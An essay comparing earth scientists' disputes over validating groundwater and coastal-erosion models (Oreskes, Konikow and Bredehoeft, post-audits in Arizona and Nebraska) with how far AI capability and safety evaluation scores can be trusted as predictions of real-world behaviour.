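# What AI evaluation can learn from earth-science disputes over unvalidated models

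## What do a model of a beach and a test of an AI system have in common?

Earth scientists build numerical models to estimate how aquifers, beaches, rivers and the climate will behave. AI developers run evaluations to estimate what their systems can do and how safely they will behave. In both fields, people act on these estimates before anyone has seen the events they predict.

Under the Western Australian Planning Commission's *State Planning Policy No. 2.6 State Coastal Planning Policy* (2013), planners on a sandy coast multiply the sea-level rise they expect over a century, 0.9 metres, by 100. They then allow a 90-metre strip of land for the erosion that the higher sea may cause. Nobody has observed that erosion, but planners use the figure to help decide where houses may stand.

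Suppose a company wants an AI system to answer the public's tax questions. Its staff write 500 questions, accountants supply the right answers, and the system answers 460 correctly, a score of 92 per cent. Based on this score, the company releases the system to customers whose questions nobody has read yet.

Earth scientists have argued for decades about how far to trust a model's output when nobody has checked it against events. The same question applies to AI evaluation, a much younger field.

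### Models, parameters and calibration

A numerical model is a set of equations that stands for a part of nature, together with the numbers that tie the equations to a particular place. The beach calculation is about as small as a model gets. Behind it lies the Bruun rule, which, according to CoastAdapt's *The Bruun Rule* (2026), an Australian guide for coastal managers, gives a quick first estimate of retreat on sandy shores. An engineering firm wrote out the equation in M P Rogers & Associates' *Coastal Vulnerability Study & Hazard Mapping*, a study of the coast of Wanneroo, north of Perth:

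R = S / tan θ

The input is S, the rise in sea level, which is the outside change whose effect the modeller wants to know. The average slope of the seabed near the shore, θ, is a parameter, meaning that it describes the place and stays fixed while the model runs. The output is R, the distance the shoreline retreats. If the seabed drops one metre in every hundred, tan θ is 0.01, and each metre of sea-level rise moves the shore back 100 metres. The state's multiplier of 100 amounts to assuming that slope.

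For Wanneroo, the firm used the state's multiplier and the state's sea-level scenario, counting from 2015. It calculated 7 metres of retreat by 2030, 20 by 2050 and 97 by 2120. The scenario ran only to 2110, so the firm extended its final rate of rise, 0.11 metres per decade, to 2120.

To these distances, planners add an allowance for a severe storm, another for any erosion trend in the historical record, and 0.2 metres a year for uncertainty. For a sandy beach with no such trend, where nobody has modelled the storm, planners use the policy's minimum storm allowance of 40 metres. The total over a century is 40 + 90 + 20 = 150 metres, which is drawn on a map as a hazard line. The Department of Transport's *Coastal Hazard Assessments* (2024) warns that the maps show areas of potential hazard, err on the side of caution by design, and do not forecast the future shoreline. People often mistake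 the line for such a forecast.

A groundwater model is much larger. The modeller divides an aquifer (a body of rock or sediment that holds water) into blocks metres or kilometres across, and a computer calculates how water moves between them. The parameters include each block's hydraulic conductivity, which is how easily water passes through it. Rainfall and pumping are typical inputs. The output is a water level for every block at every date.

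Nobody can measure the conductivity of every block. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) explains that modellers usually know the water levels best and the properties of the rock least. They therefore work backwards from the levels to the properties, which is called calibration. *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (National Research Council, 2007) defines calibration as changing the parameters, within a physically defensible range, until the output fits the observations as closely as possible.

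Suppose wells show a water table 30 metres above sea level, but the model puts it at 32. The modeller raises the conductivity, which makes water drain faster in the simulation and lowers the simulated water table, until the model matches the wells. Real calibrations involve many such comparisons at once. Reviewers who follow the State of Michigan's *Groundwater Modeling Calibration* look at flow direction and contaminant concentrations as well as water levels. *Model calibration and issues related to validation, sensitivity analysis, post-audit, uncertainty evaluation* (Tiedeman and Hill, 2007) includes changes to the model's construction, as well as to its parameters, in calibration.

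The 90-metre allowance is not fitted to the beach in question in this way. The policy sets one multiplier for sandy coasts across the state, though planners may increase the allowance where an obstacle cuts off the supply of sand.

### Capability and safety evaluations

An AI evaluation consists of a set of tasks, a way of scoring the replies and an interpretation of the score. In the tax example, the tasks are the 500 questions. A grader, either a person or a computer program, scores the system's replies against the accountants' answers. The interpretation is the belief that a system that scores 92 per cent will serve customers well. It is easy to overlook because the score can be calculated without it.

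A capability evaluation, such as the tax test, measures what an AI system can do. A smaller one might consist of 1,000 multiplications of three-digit numbers. The score would be the share of correct answers, and the interpretation would be "this system can do arithmetic."

A safety evaluation measures how an AI system behaves when it could do harm. The tax company might stage 300 conversations in which a tester poses as a customer and asks for someone else's records, then count how often the system hands them over. *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024), an essay by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gives the example of testing whether a system uses violent language. Safety and capability evaluations overlap. Testing whether a system can write a computer virus measures a capability, but testers mostly do it for safety reasons.

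Apollo Research notes that testers often want an upper bound on an AI system's capabilities, the most it could do with the best possible prompting, rather than a measure of its ordinary performance. A hazard line is also closer to a cautious limit than to a best guess. Events can stay well inside a limit without showing that it was wrong, so anyone checking such a number first has to know whether it is a limit or a best guess.

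### Which part corresponds to which

The evaluation corresponds to the model, and the AI system as people use it corresponds to nature. "Evaluation" here means the tasks, the grader, the score, and the assumptions that link the score to what will happen after release.

| | Beach | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What people want to know about | The shoreline over the next century | The system at work among its users |
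| What stands in for it | An equation, a slope and a sea-level scenario | Tasks, a grader and assumptions about use |
| The number | Retreat in metres | A score |
| A decision that rests on it | Where houses may stand | Whether to release the system |
| What could check it | Later surveys of the shore | Records of what the system did for users |

In this comparison, a test of an AI system corresponds to a groundwater model, because people use each to predict how something else will behave. The AI system corresponds to the aquifer, whose behaviour they want to predict. The terms are easy to confuse because AI developers call the trained system itself a "model". They have some reason to, since a language model is also a set of equations with parameters, often billions of them, and training adjusts those parameters to fit data much as calibration does. To keep the two apart, "model" here has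 only the earth scientists' meaning, and a trained AI is an "AI system".

"Evaluation" also means different things in the two fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Training Module on the Evaluation of Best Modeling Practices* uses "model evaluation" to mean finding out whether a model and its results are good enough to inform a decision. AI developers use the same term for giving a test to an AI system. In AI, the nearest equivalent of the agency's meaning would be finding out whether the test and its results are good enough for that purpose.

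The comparison is imperfect in one respect, because an AI test may use the same system that customers later use, while the Bruun rule is an equation and uses no sand from the beach. That makes a test more like a wave tank filled with sand from the real beach. But just as the tank leaves out the rest of the coast, the tax test leaves out the customers, with their half-remembered figures and missing documents, and what they do with the answers.

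### Internally consistent but ungrounded

Suppose the tax company is careful. It runs its test five times and gets scores between 91 and 93 per cent. Two accountants mark the answers separately and agree on nearly all of them, and an automatic grader agrees with both. A second team repeats the test from the written instructions and gets 92 per cent. The test is internally consistent, because its results agree with one another.

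However, nobody at the company has taken a sample of real customer conversations, had an accountant work out the right answers and compared the system's error rate with the 8 per cent that the test implies. Until somebody does, the score is ungrounded as a claim about customers, because a number is grounded only when somebody has checked it against independent observations of what the claim describes.

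An ungrounded score may still be right. Agreement among runs and graders shows that the 92 per cent isn't an accident of one run or one grader, but not whether the customers would get correct answers 92 per cent of the time, or 97, or 60. Apollo Research similarly separates the question of whether a test measures the right quantity from the question of how far people can trust its results. The first is close to what psychologists call construct validity. Repeated runs and agreeing graders mainly help answer the second.

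Grounding also comes in degrees, and one number can combine grounded parts with ungrounded ones. The storm allowance at Wanneroo came from SBEACH, a program that simulates how a storm reshapes a beach. Researchers had tested SBEACH against field measurements, and M P Rogers & Associates had also checked it locally. The same hazard line includes the 97 metres for 2120, but that figure depends on a rise in sea level that hasn't happened yet. Any grounding it has must come from smaller rises in the past or from other beaches. Earth scientists dispute whether such checks can ever verify a model (show that it is true), validate it (show that it is legitimate for its use) or only confirm it (lend it partial support).

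### Who relies on the numbers

In Western Australia, the users are mostly planners and developers. The Government of Western Australia's *State Planning Policy 2.6* covers day-to-day decisions on zoning, subdivision and building applications. Coastal hazard assessments help planners set the width of foreshore reserves and plan a retreat from land that may be lost to the sea. When planners approve a lot in a hazard area, the Western Australian Planning Commission expects a notice on the land title warning that erosion or flooding is likely within 100 years.

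Developers draw their plans around the lines. In M P Rogers & Associates' *Point Grey Peninsula Coastal Hazard CHRMAP*, a risk plan for a proposed development on an estuary south of Perth, the homes and main roads all lie landward of the 100-year erosion line. That line comes from a different calculation because the Bruun rule describes open coasts. Disputes can go to a tribunal, which in one case accepted that by 2120 the ocean was likely to cover an entire existing reserve and another 9.93 hectares inland, according to Community News' *Sea level rise sets back Perth coastal development*. The Department of Transport uses weaker wording than "likely" for its hazard areas.

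Nuclear regulators need forecasts over far longer periods. In 1994, when Oreskes and colleagues wrote, the United States was considering Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a permanent store for high-level nuclear waste, and scientists were using models to predict how contaminants would behave at proposed disposal sites. *Guidelines for model calibration and application to flow simulation* (Hill, D'Agnese and Faunt, 2000) works through the calibration of a groundwater model for the Death Valley region, which includes the mountain. The law can require agencies to show that such models deserve trust. Oreskes and colleagues cite *Ohio v. EPA*, a case about emission limits for power plants, in which a federal appeals court held the government liable because it had not tried to find out how reliable its model was.

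AI developers use evaluations to decide whether a system is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. Apollo Research wrote in January 2024 that evaluations already underpinned many "responsible scaling policies", in which a company commits in advance to precautions that depend on how dangerous its systems prove to be. It also anticipated laws that would tie risk thresholds to particular evaluations. A company that stood to lose a great deal of money by not releasing a system might then challenge the result in court.

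## Can a model of a natural system be proved right?

In the early 1990s, hydrologists began to argue in print about whether groundwater models could be validated. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, held that such a model is a scientific hypothesis, which tests can refute but never prove. Two years later, Oreskes and colleagues extended the claim to numerical models of all natural systems and gave it a stricter logical form.

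The US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", and the International Atomic Energy Agency used similar words. Oreskes and colleagues argued against these official definitions as well as looser uses of the term, because they thought nobody could establish that a model does this, even in theory.

### Only closed systems can be verified

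"Verify" comes from the Latin *verus*, "true", and Oreskes and colleagues take the word literally. The obvious way to try to verify a model is to check whether a prediction derived from it comes true.

"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (Oreskes et al., 1994) illustrates the difficulty of verifying a model with the example of a scientist who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains the next day. It rains, but when a colleague calls, nobody is home. The colleague concludes that the statement was false, then learns that the scientist left because their mother had died. The scientist had meant the promise, but it didn't allow for other reasons to leave the house.

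A system is open when factors that its description omits or only partly covers can affect it. The scientist's day was an open system, and so is an aquifer. Closed systems are formal ones, such as arithmetic, where people fix the meaning of every symbol and nothing else can interfere. Even geometry becomes open when someone applies it to the world. Oreskes points out in a later essay, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, that a straight line is the shortest distance between two points on a flat surface, but on the globe the shortest route is an arc.

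Oreskes and colleagues state the logic a little loosely. They write that the truth of p guarantees q only if the system is closed, whereas in ordinary logic a true "if p, then q" guarantees q whenever p is true. But for anything in nature, "if p, then q" is itself true only with the qualification "other things being equal". They say much the same in a note, and their argument still holds with this correction.

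### What leaves a model of nature open

Parts of a model can be closed, so a programmer may be able to prove that a routine solves its equation correctly. But the model also needs field data, such as the conductivity and porosity of every block, and these data are always incomplete. More drilling would not fully solve this, because closely spaced holes can change how water moves through the rock. Oreskes and colleagues remark that one would have to mine out the whole region to know its properties perfectly.

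The measurements are also on too small a scale. A laboratory may test a piece of rock that fits in the hand, while a block in the model is 100 metres across. Averaging many samples may not give the right figure for the block, because a single crack between the samples may carry most of the water. Pumping tests in wells measure larger volumes, but modellers never have them for every block.

Finally, the data also contain inferences. Geochemists often assume that the minerals in a rock have reached equilibrium with the water around them, because they don't know how fast the reactions run. Many rocks show signs that their minerals have not reached equilibrium. Even the Earth's average temperature is calculated rather than measured directly.

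Philosophers call such background conditions auxiliary hypotheses or assumptions. They are what must be true, besides the main hypothesis, for a test to show what it seems to show. When a prediction fails, one of them may be wrong. Oreskes gives the example of Copernicus, who proposed in the sixteenth century that the Earth moves around the sun. If it does, the stars should seem to shift position over the year. Astronomers looked for the shift, found none, and many rejected the theory. They had wrongly assumed that the stars were fairly close and that their instruments could detect the shift.

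### Why a match proves so little

A successful prediction brings its own difficulty, because different models can produce the same output. Scientists call this nonuniqueness, and philosophers call it underdetermination.

A small aquifer makes the point. Take a strip of sand between two parallel canals with the same fixed water level. Rain soaks in and drains sideways to the canals. For steady flow, a standard textbook formula gives the height of the water table:

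h² = h₀² + (R / K) · x · (L − x)

Here h is the height of the water table above the base of the sand, at distance x from one canal. The water in both canals stands at height h₀, and the canals are a distance L apart. R is the rate at which rain reaches the water table, and K is the conductivity of the sand.

Water levels depend only on the ratio of recharge to conductivity, R / K. A modeller who assumes 100 millimetres of recharge a year and a conductivity of 5 metres a day gets the same water table as one who assumes 200 millimetres and 10 metres a day. Nobody could tell the two models apart by measuring water levels, however many wells they used. But water moves twice as fast in the model with the larger numbers, so a spilled chemical would reach the canal in half the time.

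Errors can cancel in a model of the same aquifer. If the true recharge is 100 millimetres and the modeller enters 200, calibration will double the conductivity to compensate. The model then fits every well even though both numbers are wrong. Oreskes and colleagues stress that a modeller often cannot tell that this has happened.

A different kind of measurement can help. Gauging the flow into the canals would show which of the two models was wrong. Oreskes and colleagues would answer that other pairs of models would still fit the larger set of data, and that scientists choose between them on grounds such as simplicity, for which they have little evidence. That is logically correct, but in practice it matters a great deal whether the remaining models give different answers to the question someone has to decide.

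Inferring that a model is true because its predictions match observations is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. In the rain example, the colleague calls again on another day, finds the scientist at home working, and concludes that it must be raining. But the sun may be out, and the scientist may have stayed home because the paper is important. Similarly, Ptolemy's system, which wrongly put the Earth at the centre, predicted the positions of the planets more accurately than Copernicus's did until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits decades later.

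A match between prediction and observation is still evidence for a hypothesis, but it is strong evidence only if the match would have been unlikely had the hypothesis been false. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days and the scientist always stays home when it rains. If the scientist is also home on half of the dry days, finding them there raises the probability of rain from 30 to 46 per cent. If they are home on only one dry day in ten, it raises the probability to 81 per cent.

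Calibration greatly weakens the evidence a fit provides, because it makes a fit likely whether or not the model is right. Oreskes writes that calibration without constraints makes a model refutation-proof. Some hydrologists keep back part of their data for a second check, but Oreskes and colleagues observe that they usually have to readjust the model then too. They suggest that a model that needs new adjustments whenever new data arrive has only "forced empirical adequacy".

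A good fit to the past also does not guarantee a good forecast. An input error too small to notice in twenty years of records may matter over a thousand years, and conditions may change.

### Confirmation, by degrees

Oreskes and colleagues conclude that a model can only be confirmed, meaning that it gains partial support when its predictions match observations. More matching observations give more support, especially if they are of different kinds. Some nuclear-waste modellers argued that testing a model in conditions that did not matter to the regulator was wasteful. Oreskes and colleagues disagree, because success in unfamiliar conditions supports the ideas built into the model, and failure shows its limits.

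They accept a narrow use of the word "validation". A valid contract is one that nothing has nullified, and a valid argument contains no obvious errors of logic. By analogy, a model is valid if it is internally consistent and has no known or detectable flaws. They think this might suit a general-purpose computer program, such as the groundwater code MODFLOW, before anyone has entered the numbers for a particular site. It doesn't suit the results for that site, which depend on those numbers.

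They prefer the term "bench-marking" for checking a program against an exact mathematical solution. The term comes from surveying, where a benchmark is an accepted reference point whose absolute value nobody can know. A program that passes such a check solves its equations correctly in that case, but the equations may still describe the aquifer badly.

Nuclear-waste modellers commonly "validated" a model by comparing its output with laboratory tests, field tests or similar natural sites. Oreskes and colleagues make the broader claim that consistency within a system, or between systems, "entails nothing" about how reliably the model represents nature. They are right that consistency can't prove a model reliable, but it would be too strong to say that it offers no support, since they themselves count laboratory and field tests as forms of confirmation. Agreement between two computer programs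 is much weaker support than such tests, because both programs may solve the same wrong equations.

If models cannot prove anything, their main value is heuristic, meaning they help people find out what to study next. A modeller can change one input at a time to see which matters most, and therefore where new measurements would help most. Oreskes and colleagues think models are most useful when scientists use them to challenge accepted ideas. They advise suspicion when somebody asks for a model to support a result chosen in advance.

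They add in one sentence, without further argument, that the same is no doubt true of many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models. They do not say which AI models they mean, and the sentence does not mention tests of AI systems. Still, the premises apply fairly easily to the tax test, which leaves out the customers and has an answer key that depends on the accountants' judgement. A system could also score 92 per cent either because it can apply tax law or because it has seen similar questions in training.

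### Three kinds of openness and the complexity paradox

In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes distinguishes three ways a model can be open. Its concept may be incomplete or wrong, because the modeller has to decide what to leave out. Its equations may fit the natural process only roughly, and its inputs may poorly represent the real features of the place.

A model can be open and still be good. The odds in poker hold only if nobody cheats, even though the game seems closed because everyone knows which cards are in the deck. Likewise, a model with well-measured inputs and well-tested equations may still fail because of a factor that nobody has recognised.

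Oreskes argues that adding what is missing from a model leads to a "complexity paradox": the more realistic the model becomes, the harder it is to tell whether a test of it means anything. Each new process brings parameters to estimate and assumptions about how those parameters interact with the rest of the model. She cites O'Neill's 1973 work on models of how radioactive substances move through ecosystems. As O'Neill added variables, the systematic bias from any one of them shrank, but the measurement errors accumulated and the predictions became more uncertain.

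If each process in a groundwater model adds an independent error of typically 3 centimetres to the simulated water level, four processes give a combined error of about 6 centimetres and sixteen give about 12. Because the errors are independent, the combined error grows with the square root of the number of processes.

However, a simple model may only look more certain. Leaving out a process amounts to assuming that its effect is exactly zero. When the modeller puts the process back, the wider range of predictions may reflect the real uncertainty better. The paradox is more convincing as a point about testing, because a model with sixty adjustable parameters can fit many records for the wrong reasons. People also tend to trust such a model more because it looks like the real place.

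### Does the argument apply to all of science?

Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) call the impossibility of verification "hardly news" in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*. Statisticians have taught for decades that data can reject a hypothesis or fail to reject it, but never prove it. Sornette and colleagues also quote Sterman, who wrote that any theory is unverifiable in this sense, whether it is a large computer program or the simplest equations.

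Oreskes and colleagues accept that nobody can verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind, and they write that complexity only makes this more obvious. So their argument alone gives no reason to trust the predicted time of an eclipse more than the predicted position of a beach in 2120.

Oreskes's later essay gives a better reason, the record of past predictions. An eclipse depends on a few quantities that hardly change, and astronomers have checked eclipse predictions against the sky for centuries. Weather is chaotic, but the US National Weather Service issues about 10 million forecasts a year, and meteorologists have repeatedly adjusted their models after failures. Someone who models a single waste site far into the future has no such chance to correct the model. On this view, whether a model is trustworthy depends less on logic than on how often modellers have been able to find their mistakes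 by comparing its predictions with events.

Sornette and colleagues also argue that a model can be validated to some degree if it is used for approximate answers on a large scale. Mathematicians have shown that for some complex systems, the only way to learn the future state is to let the system run. Physicists can still make approximate predictions on a larger scale, such as the temperature of a gas rather than the path of each molecule. This approach should work for the average water table across a valley, but it helps less in predicting whether a chemical will reach a particular well, since that may depend on a single seam of gravel.

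### Confidence instead of certainty

*On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) reviews an exchange in which the hydrogeologist Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues answered Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992. De Marsily and his colleagues thought it pointless to doubt the foundations of a groundwater model, which are Darcy's law and the principle that water doesn't appear or vanish. Darcy's law relates the flow of water through a material to the difference in pressure and the material's conductivity. It fails in a few special cases, but they judged that these seldom matter.

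They said the remaining uncertainty was in the parameters and geometry of the aquifer, so they wanted modellers to predict data not used in calibration. Successful predictions would increase confidence in the model without making that confidence complete. Oreskes and colleagues quote them as saying that they did not want certainty and would be satisfied with "engineering confidence".

This answers one part of the case quite well. If the equations are as secure as de Marsily and colleagues say, a groundwater model is open mainly in its concept and its inputs. But those are the sources of error in the canal example. Both models conserve water and obey Darcy's law, yet their predicted arrival times for the chemical differ by a factor of two.

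In their reply, Konikow and Bredehoeft agreed that modellers should check old predictions, but they objected to the word "valid" because it misleads the public. Oreskes and colleagues called the French position commendably honest, and added that the public would react very differently to "engineering confidence" than to a "verified" model. By this point the two sides seem to disagree more about how to describe models to other people than about what modellers should do.

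Andréassian traces some of the dispute to a confusion between explaining and predicting. He adopts the ecologist Caswell's 1976 suggestion that scientists judge the two separately. A model may predict well enough to count as validated even though the theory behind it has been refuted, as with Ptolemy's model. Andréassian concludes that validation is possible and necessary, provided modellers judge predictions against measurements they did not use in calibration.

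### Validation for a stated use

Engineers mostly avoid the problem by defining the words differently. For them, verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that engineers can do this with high confidence and that validation is the main difficulty. They add that nobody can judge a model valid or invalid without quantifying the uncertainty in its inputs, a point similar to the one Oreskes and colleagues make about incomplete data.

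Sornette and colleagues take their definition of validation from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics: determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. Validation is therefore a matter of degree, and they describe it as a gradual build-up of trust, to which a new experiment adds more than a repeat of an old one. Apart from the terminology, this is very like confirmation, including the preference for varied tests.

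The engineers' approach depends on suitable experiments. An aircraft designer can test a wing in a wind tunnel under conditions close to those of flight, but nobody can expose a beach to a century of sea-level rise in advance. Nordstrom (2012), a geochemist at the US Geological Survey, accepts that the usual meaning of validation may be common in engineering and useful in law, but thinks it contradicts scientific practice.

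Someone also has to decide when a model is good enough. Oreskes and colleagues make this point against modellers who called a model adequate if it could be used to show compliance with federal regulations. That test assumes the regulations themselves are adequate.

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, separates the senses of the words most fully. He defines validation as showing that a model meets a stated standard of performance, under stated conditions, for a stated purpose. If the conditions change, the model needs to be validated again. He calls a promise to validate a model "by comparison with empirical data" meaningless until the modeller says how close the match must be.

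| Word | Oreskes and colleagues | Rykiel |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Showing that a model is true | Showing that the program correctly carries out the modeller's ideas |
| Validation | Showing that a model is legitimate, with no known flaws | Showing that it meets a stated standard for a stated use |
| Confirmation | Partial support from agreement with observation | In ordinary speech, a synonym of validation |

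Rykiel fairly objects that dictionaries treat "confirm", "verify" and "validate" as near-synonyms, so a member of the public who hears that data "confirmed" a model may be as misled as one who hears that they "validated" it. He also regards a simulation as an analogy rather than a chain of deductions, so in his view it needs to agree with the real system only on the points that matter for its use.

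Yet he agrees with Oreskes and colleagues on the main issue, that successful predictions do not show that a model's account of causes is right. His definition allows a model to be called "validated", but the label is useful only when the standard, conditions and purpose are stated with it.

### Is it easier to prove a model wrong?

Konikow and Bredehoeft took their position from the philosopher Karl Popper. In a follow-up, *Ground-water models* (Bredehoeft and Konikow, 1993), they repeated his view that scientists can invalidate a theory but never validate it. The idea is attractive because it seems to let modellers be sure of one thing, that a failed prediction proves the model wrong.

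But failures depend on auxiliary assumptions as much as successes do. The astronomers who looked for the predicted shift in the stars didn't find it and drew the wrong conclusion. Rykiel retells a case in which modellers spent two months re-analysing a model after a mismatch, before somebody discovered that the mismatch came from misreading the data.

Oreskes and colleagues discuss this difficulty in their notes, acknowledging that scientists routinely adjust a model to save it and that philosophers still dispute when the adjusting should stop. They nevertheless agree with Popper that a theory can be proved false but not true. But a mismatch shows only that something is wrong somewhere in the combination of model, inputs and data, and finding the error takes more work.

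Every aquifer model is wrong by some amount at some wells, so strict invalidation would reject them all. To reject only the bad ones, people have to decide how much error to accept, and that depends on the engineers' question of what the model is for. For this reason Roache, an engineer who wrote early textbooks on verification and validation, has objected that people misapply Popper's philosophy to computational physics.

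Bredehoeft and Konikow's other reason for dropping the words was that they thought the public hears "validated" as "correct", whatever caveats the modeller attaches. This reason does not depend on Popper.

### From validation to evaluation

Oreskes (1998), in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, shifted the argument from truth to reliability. She wrote that nobody can demonstrate the predictive reliability of a model of a complex natural system before people use it. This answers de Marsily and the engineers by the standard they had set, since they had asked for reliable predictions, not truth.

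Oreskes uses lead poisoning to illustrate four kinds of uncertainty. Scientists do not fully understand how lead moves through the body, which is a theoretical uncertainty. They can hardly measure how much lead a particular child swallows, which is an empirical one. They simplify the inputs, for instance by using measurements from a single moment to represent years of exposure. And they assume that the system stays the same over time. The basic concept may also be wrong. Oreskes remarks that if astronomers had run Ptolemy's system on a computer, they would have had every right to call it validated.

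The claim about reliability is probably too sweeping for systems that repeat often. A weather service with years of checked forecasts has good evidence about how reliable tomorrow's forecast will be. The claim is much stronger for a model built for one place and run far into the future.

Oreskes objected that "calling a model validated does not make it valid", and proposed that modellers speak instead of "evaluation", which does not presuppose a good result. She did not expect the new word to reduce the uncertainties. In 1994 she and her colleagues had already recommended grades such as excellent, good, fair and poor, and noted that they had never seen a paper whose authors announced that the data invalidated their model.

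The US National Research Council adopted "evaluation" in its 2007 guidance, observing that some of the older terms suggested a single act of approval. Andréassian thinks the change makes sense but doubts that it will catch on. He points out that the French still say "sport" even though they have official replacements for many English words.

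## What happened when groundwater forecasts were checked years later?

Hydrologists who argued about validation in the early 1990s had evidence as well as logic to draw on. Some of them had published water-level forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s, and by the 1980s a few of the forecast dates had passed. Others then checked those forecasts against what had happened.

### How a post-audit works

A groundwater forecast is usually conditional. The modeller estimates how far the water table will fall by a certain year if farmers and towns pump a certain amount. A post-audit checks that forecast years later against what happened.

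Checking a groundwater forecast years later requires the original forecast, its assumptions, and well measurements taken since. Holding back the last few years of the old record to test the model is quicker, but the National Academies' *Issues in the Development and Use of Models* (1990) explains why this is a weaker test. Groundwater responds so slowly that earlier pumping still affects the later years, so the two parts of the record are not independent.

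Once the date has passed, the auditor compares the forecast with the measured levels. They may differ because the modeller assumed the wrong amount of pumping, because the model calculates the wrong decline even from the right amount, or both. To separate these errors, the auditor can rerun the old model with the actual pumping. Suppose the forecast was a fall of 10 metres, the water fell 6, and the rerun gives 7. A water manager who relied on the forecast was wrong by 4 metres, of which 3 came from the assumed pumping and 1 from the model or its other inputs.

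### Central Arizona, 1965 to 1974

*Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model* (Konikow, 1986) is the best-known audit. It checks a forecast for the Salt River and lower Santa Cruz River basins in central Arizona, where wells draw on river sediment. In 1968, a hydrologist named Anderson calibrated a model of these basins to data from 1923 to 1964 and used it to forecast water-level changes over the next ten years. The model was an electric analog, a network of electrical parts in which voltage stands for water level and current for flow. It was calibrated on about four years of data for each year it forecast, so this looks like a fairly easy test.

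Konikow compared the forecast with measurements from 77 wells. The predicted declines in water level were consistently too large, by an average of 73 feet (22 metres). The errors varied from well to well, with a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 metres). Predicted and observed changes were poorly correlated, so the forecast was not much help in identifying where water levels would fall most.

Anderson's assumption about total pumping was badly wrong, and Konikow found that this could account for the average error in the predicted water levels. It did not explain why the errors varied from place to place, since the largest errors in pumping and the largest errors in water level occurred in different places.

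The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the pumping explains. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the square of the standard deviation:

73² + 47² = 5,329 + 2,209 = 7,538

The average error makes up 71 per cent of this total. Even if knowing the total pumping in advance had removed all of the average error, Anderson's forecast would still have missed by around 47 feet at a typical well.

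Konikow suggested two possible causes for the rest. The model treated a three-dimensional body of sediment as two-dimensional, and it left out land subsidence. When water levels fall, layers of clay can compact and squeeze out water, which slows the fall in nearby wells. He did not show that either was a cause.

### A good forecast from two wrong numbers

In Nebraska, a model of the heavily irrigated Blue River Basin seemed to do much better. Modellers used it in 1965 to forecast water-level declines for 1982. According to the US Geological Survey's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources*, the forecast and measured declines were somewhat similar in size, although the measured pattern was more complicated.

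Alley and Emery (1986), in *Groundwater model of the Blue River basin, Nebraska*, examined why the model had predicted larger water-level declines than occurred. The modellers had assumed too little pumping, which should have made the predicted declines too small. But the model's storage coefficient, the amount of water an aquifer releases for each metre its level falls, was apparently too low. The model also underestimated how much of the pumped water would come from other sources, such as streams.

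A simple water balance shows how these errors can cancel:

decline = (water pumped − water replaced) / storage coefficient

Both amounts of water here are depths, as if the water were spread evenly over the basin. In an invented example, a modeller assumes that farmers will pump 1 metre of water, that streams will replace a tenth of it, and that the storage coefficient is 0.1. The model then forecasts a fall of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 metres. The farmers actually pump 2 metres, streams replace a fifth of it, and the coefficient is 0.2, so the water falls 1.6 / 0.2 = 8 metres. The forecast is only 1 metre off, but if the auditor puts the real pumping into the old model, it gives 1.8 / 0.1 = 18 metres.

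The Blue River model failed in the same way. If it had used the actual withdrawals, it would have predicted much greater declines for 1982 than were measured. An auditor who compared only the maps of predicted and measured decline would probably have passed the model.

The US Geological Survey traces part of the problem to the calibration data. By 1965, groundwater levels had declined significantly only in the northern part of the basin, so the records showed little about how the aquifer would respond to heavy pumping. Post-audits commonly find that the calibration period was too short to show such a response. A process such as seepage from a river may hardly matter under light pumping but matter a great deal when pumping doubles.

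In 1992 Anderson and Woessner reviewed five post-audits in *The role of the postaudit in model validation*. None of the five models had forecast accurately.

### Three case histories from 1992

Konikow and Bredehoeft offered three case histories to support their claim that nobody can validate a groundwater model. They used the cases mainly to show that calibration does not single out one model.

The first was the Dakota Aquifer, a sandstone that lies under much of South Dakota. In a simple concept of such an aquifer, water enters where the sandstone reaches the surface and flows sideways through it, sealed in by shale. In later simulations, most of the water entered and left the sandstone by leaking through the layers around it, and most of the water that wells released from storage also came from those layers. Measurements of water levels in the sandstone alone may not show which concept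 is right.

The second concerned salt beds in New Mexico, where the US government was building the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for radioactive waste. The salt contains a little brine, which seeps into any hole people drill, and the amount matters because brine could eventually reach the waste. Webb (1992) reports in *Brine Inflow Sensitivity Study for Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Boreholes* that scientists were using a simple model of flow through uniform rock to infer the salt's properties from measured inflow. The model had limited success with some of the data that was recent at the time.

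A Dutch group tried to fit a single model to all the experiments at the site, including one in a tunnel 107 metres long. *INTRAVAL phase 2, test case WIPP-I Modeling brine migration in rock salt* reports their general conclusion that Darcy's law describes the movement of brine, provided the model also allows for changes in the structure of the salt. Salt creeps towards an opening and cracks around it, so the digging may cause some of the inflow. A modeller who leaves out these changes can still fit a few years of inflow by adjusting the permeability, but the forecast for the closed repository may be quite different from one that includes them.

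The third was the upper Coachella Valley in California, where water managers refill the aquifer with water from the Colorado River. A study published in 1978 predicted the effects on water levels and water quality, and Konikow and a colleague checked its accuracy in 1990. Reichard and Meadows re-examined the valley in *Evaluation of a Ground-Water Flow and Transport Model* (1992) and used well logs to identify several zones of differing permeability. Such zones affect the path of the river water more than the average water level.

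These cases are better evidence for nonuniqueness than for a general failure of forecasting, because only the Coachella study made a forecast that was later checked against events. Konikow and Bredehoeft concluded that the usual tests are "only a limited demonstration of the reliability of the model", and that modellers should call them history matching or model testing.

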